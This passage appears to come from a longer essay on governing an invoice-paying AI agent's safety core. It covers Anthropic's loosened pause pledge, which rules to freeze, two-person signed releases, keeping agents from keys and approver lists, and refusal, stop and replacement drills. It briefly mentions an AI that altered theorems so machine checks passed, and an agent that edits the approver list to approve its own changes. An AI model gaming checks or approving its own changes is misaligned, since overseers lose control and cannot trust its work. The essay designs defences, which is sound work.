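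Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes Anthropic's main reason, which was that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could be less safe. Anthropic had also hoped the industry would come to agree on the risks, but it had not. Firstpost reports that the company also cited stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic replaced the fixed trigger with more flexible responses.

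Critics thought Anthropic had abandoned a promise while continuing to race. In November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026). The statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while trying to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision.

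Anthropic's argument depends on what its competitors do, so it doesn't apply to a payment limit, which protects the company whether or not other firms have one. The critics' concern does apply to a frozen core, unless someone other than the people it restrains has to approve changes. Anthropic (2026) calls its policy voluntary, and no outsider had to agree to the change. People who can repeal a rule on their own may do so when it becomes hard to follow, which is often when it matters most.

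### The case against freezing

Mistakes in a frozen core can't be fixed. If MCP's designers had frozen the March 2025 rules, malicious servers could still obtain access tokens meant for other tools. Attackers also get better tools, so a flaw that nobody could find one year may be easy for a model to find the next.

New risks are a separate problem, and how much they matter depends on how the core handles actions it has no rule for. If it refuses them, an outdated core mostly makes the agent less useful. An agent that has learned to negotiate, for example, could not sign contracts until the company using it added a check for them. If the core allows anything that no rule forbids, each new ability may create a new danger. Refusing by default doesn't help when a permitted action becomes dangerous, such as a payment to an approved supplier who has become dishonest.

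A company can also keep only some of its rules fixed. Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (2026) to train its general-access models. The document sets a few firm rules for especially high-stakes cases and elsewhere explains why the model should act in certain ways. Anthropic can revise those explanations as it learns more. Both kinds of guidance are taught through training rather than enforced.

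A core could divide its rules in a similar way. Three could be permanent: every payment goes through the check, no agent can edit the log, and a stop lasts until a person lifts it. The company could revise the rest, such as currencies and holding times, and record its reasons. If it records that the 70-minute hold assumes an hourly check of the queue, a later reviewer can tell when that assumption is no longer true. QUIC's short list of permanent features follows the same idea, but applying the idea to a core for AI agents is an inference.

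### Who may change the core

AI will probably write many of the changes. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The altered theorems in Woodcock and colleagues' experiment show that an AI author needs supervision even when a machine checks its work.

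The usual precaution is to separate the author of a change from the people who approve it. For the invoice agent's core, a release might work like this:

1. A developer or an AI agent writes the change in a copy of the core's code.
2. Two people who didn't write it read the change and test it on a machine the author can't reach.
3. Each of them signs the finished program with a private key, a secret number that produces a signature only for that exact program.
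4. The machine running the core verifies both signatures, checks that the version number is higher than the current one, and installs the program.

If anyone alters the program after step 3, the signatures no longer match. The version check stops an attacker from reinstalling an old, properly signed release with a known flaw. To go back to an earlier design, the company has to sign it again under a new version number.

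Suppose three people hold keys and any two can approve a release. If each key has an independent 1% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that at least two are stolen is about 0.03%. The thefts would not be independent if all three people kept their keys on laptops that the same agent could access.

A signature proves who approved a program, but not that they understood it. People rarely rejected dangerous commands in Anthropic's test of approval requests, though they would probably do better if they only had to review two releases a year of a 300-line program. But if both approvers rely on the same AI model to explain the change, one mistake by that model could mislead them both.

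The agents that the core governs should have no access to the signing keys, the list of approvers, the test results or the program that installs updates. For example, an agent that can edit the list of approvers can approve its own changes. OpenAI applies a small version of this rule to Codex, which cannot change its own settings folder.

To keep the company from weakening the core under pressure, any release that allows something new could require a signature from an outside auditor who holds one of the keys. A release that only adds refusals could skip this signature, much as Progent accepts narrower rules automatically, but it would still need tests because a faulty refusal can stop every payment. Signed releases are common in ordinary software, but the proposal to give an outsider a veto over an agent's core has no track record.

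### Practising refusals, stops and replacements

Greasing keeps internet protocols changeable by using their extension mechanisms before anyone needs them. A company could exercise its core for the same reason.

| Exercise | Closest thing people have tried | What nobody has shown for an agent's core |
|---|---|---|
| Routine refusals | Greasing in TLS | That tools handle real refusals better after practice |
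| Stop drills | More than 200 Cloudflare staff practised emergency access in 2026 | That staff can stop an agent mid-task without leaving a mess |
| Trial replacements | QUIC version 2 exists mainly for practice, and MCP developers had ten weeks to test the July release | That a company can replace the core while its agents keep working |

The company would regularly send requests that the core must reject, such as €2,000.01 to an approved supplier or €10 to an unknown one. This tests the tools as well as the core, since a tool that has never received a refusal may crash or keep retrying. The values should vary so that programmers don't write special code for them.

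In a stop drill, staff would halt an agent without warning, time how long it takes to stop, and check what it left unfinished. If a payment leaves the bank during the drill, some tool can bypass the core.

A trial replacement could begin by sending the same requests to the old and new cores, with only the old one able to reach the bank. Staff would investigate every difference between their decisions. Ordinary traffic is unlikely to reveal rare faults: if the new core mishandles one request in 1,000, a trial with 300 invoices has only a 26% chance of including such a request. The company should therefore add old requests from the log and invented unusual cases, such as a blank limit or a supplier paid in dollars. It could then move one of its five agents to the new core, move it back, and record which tools broke.
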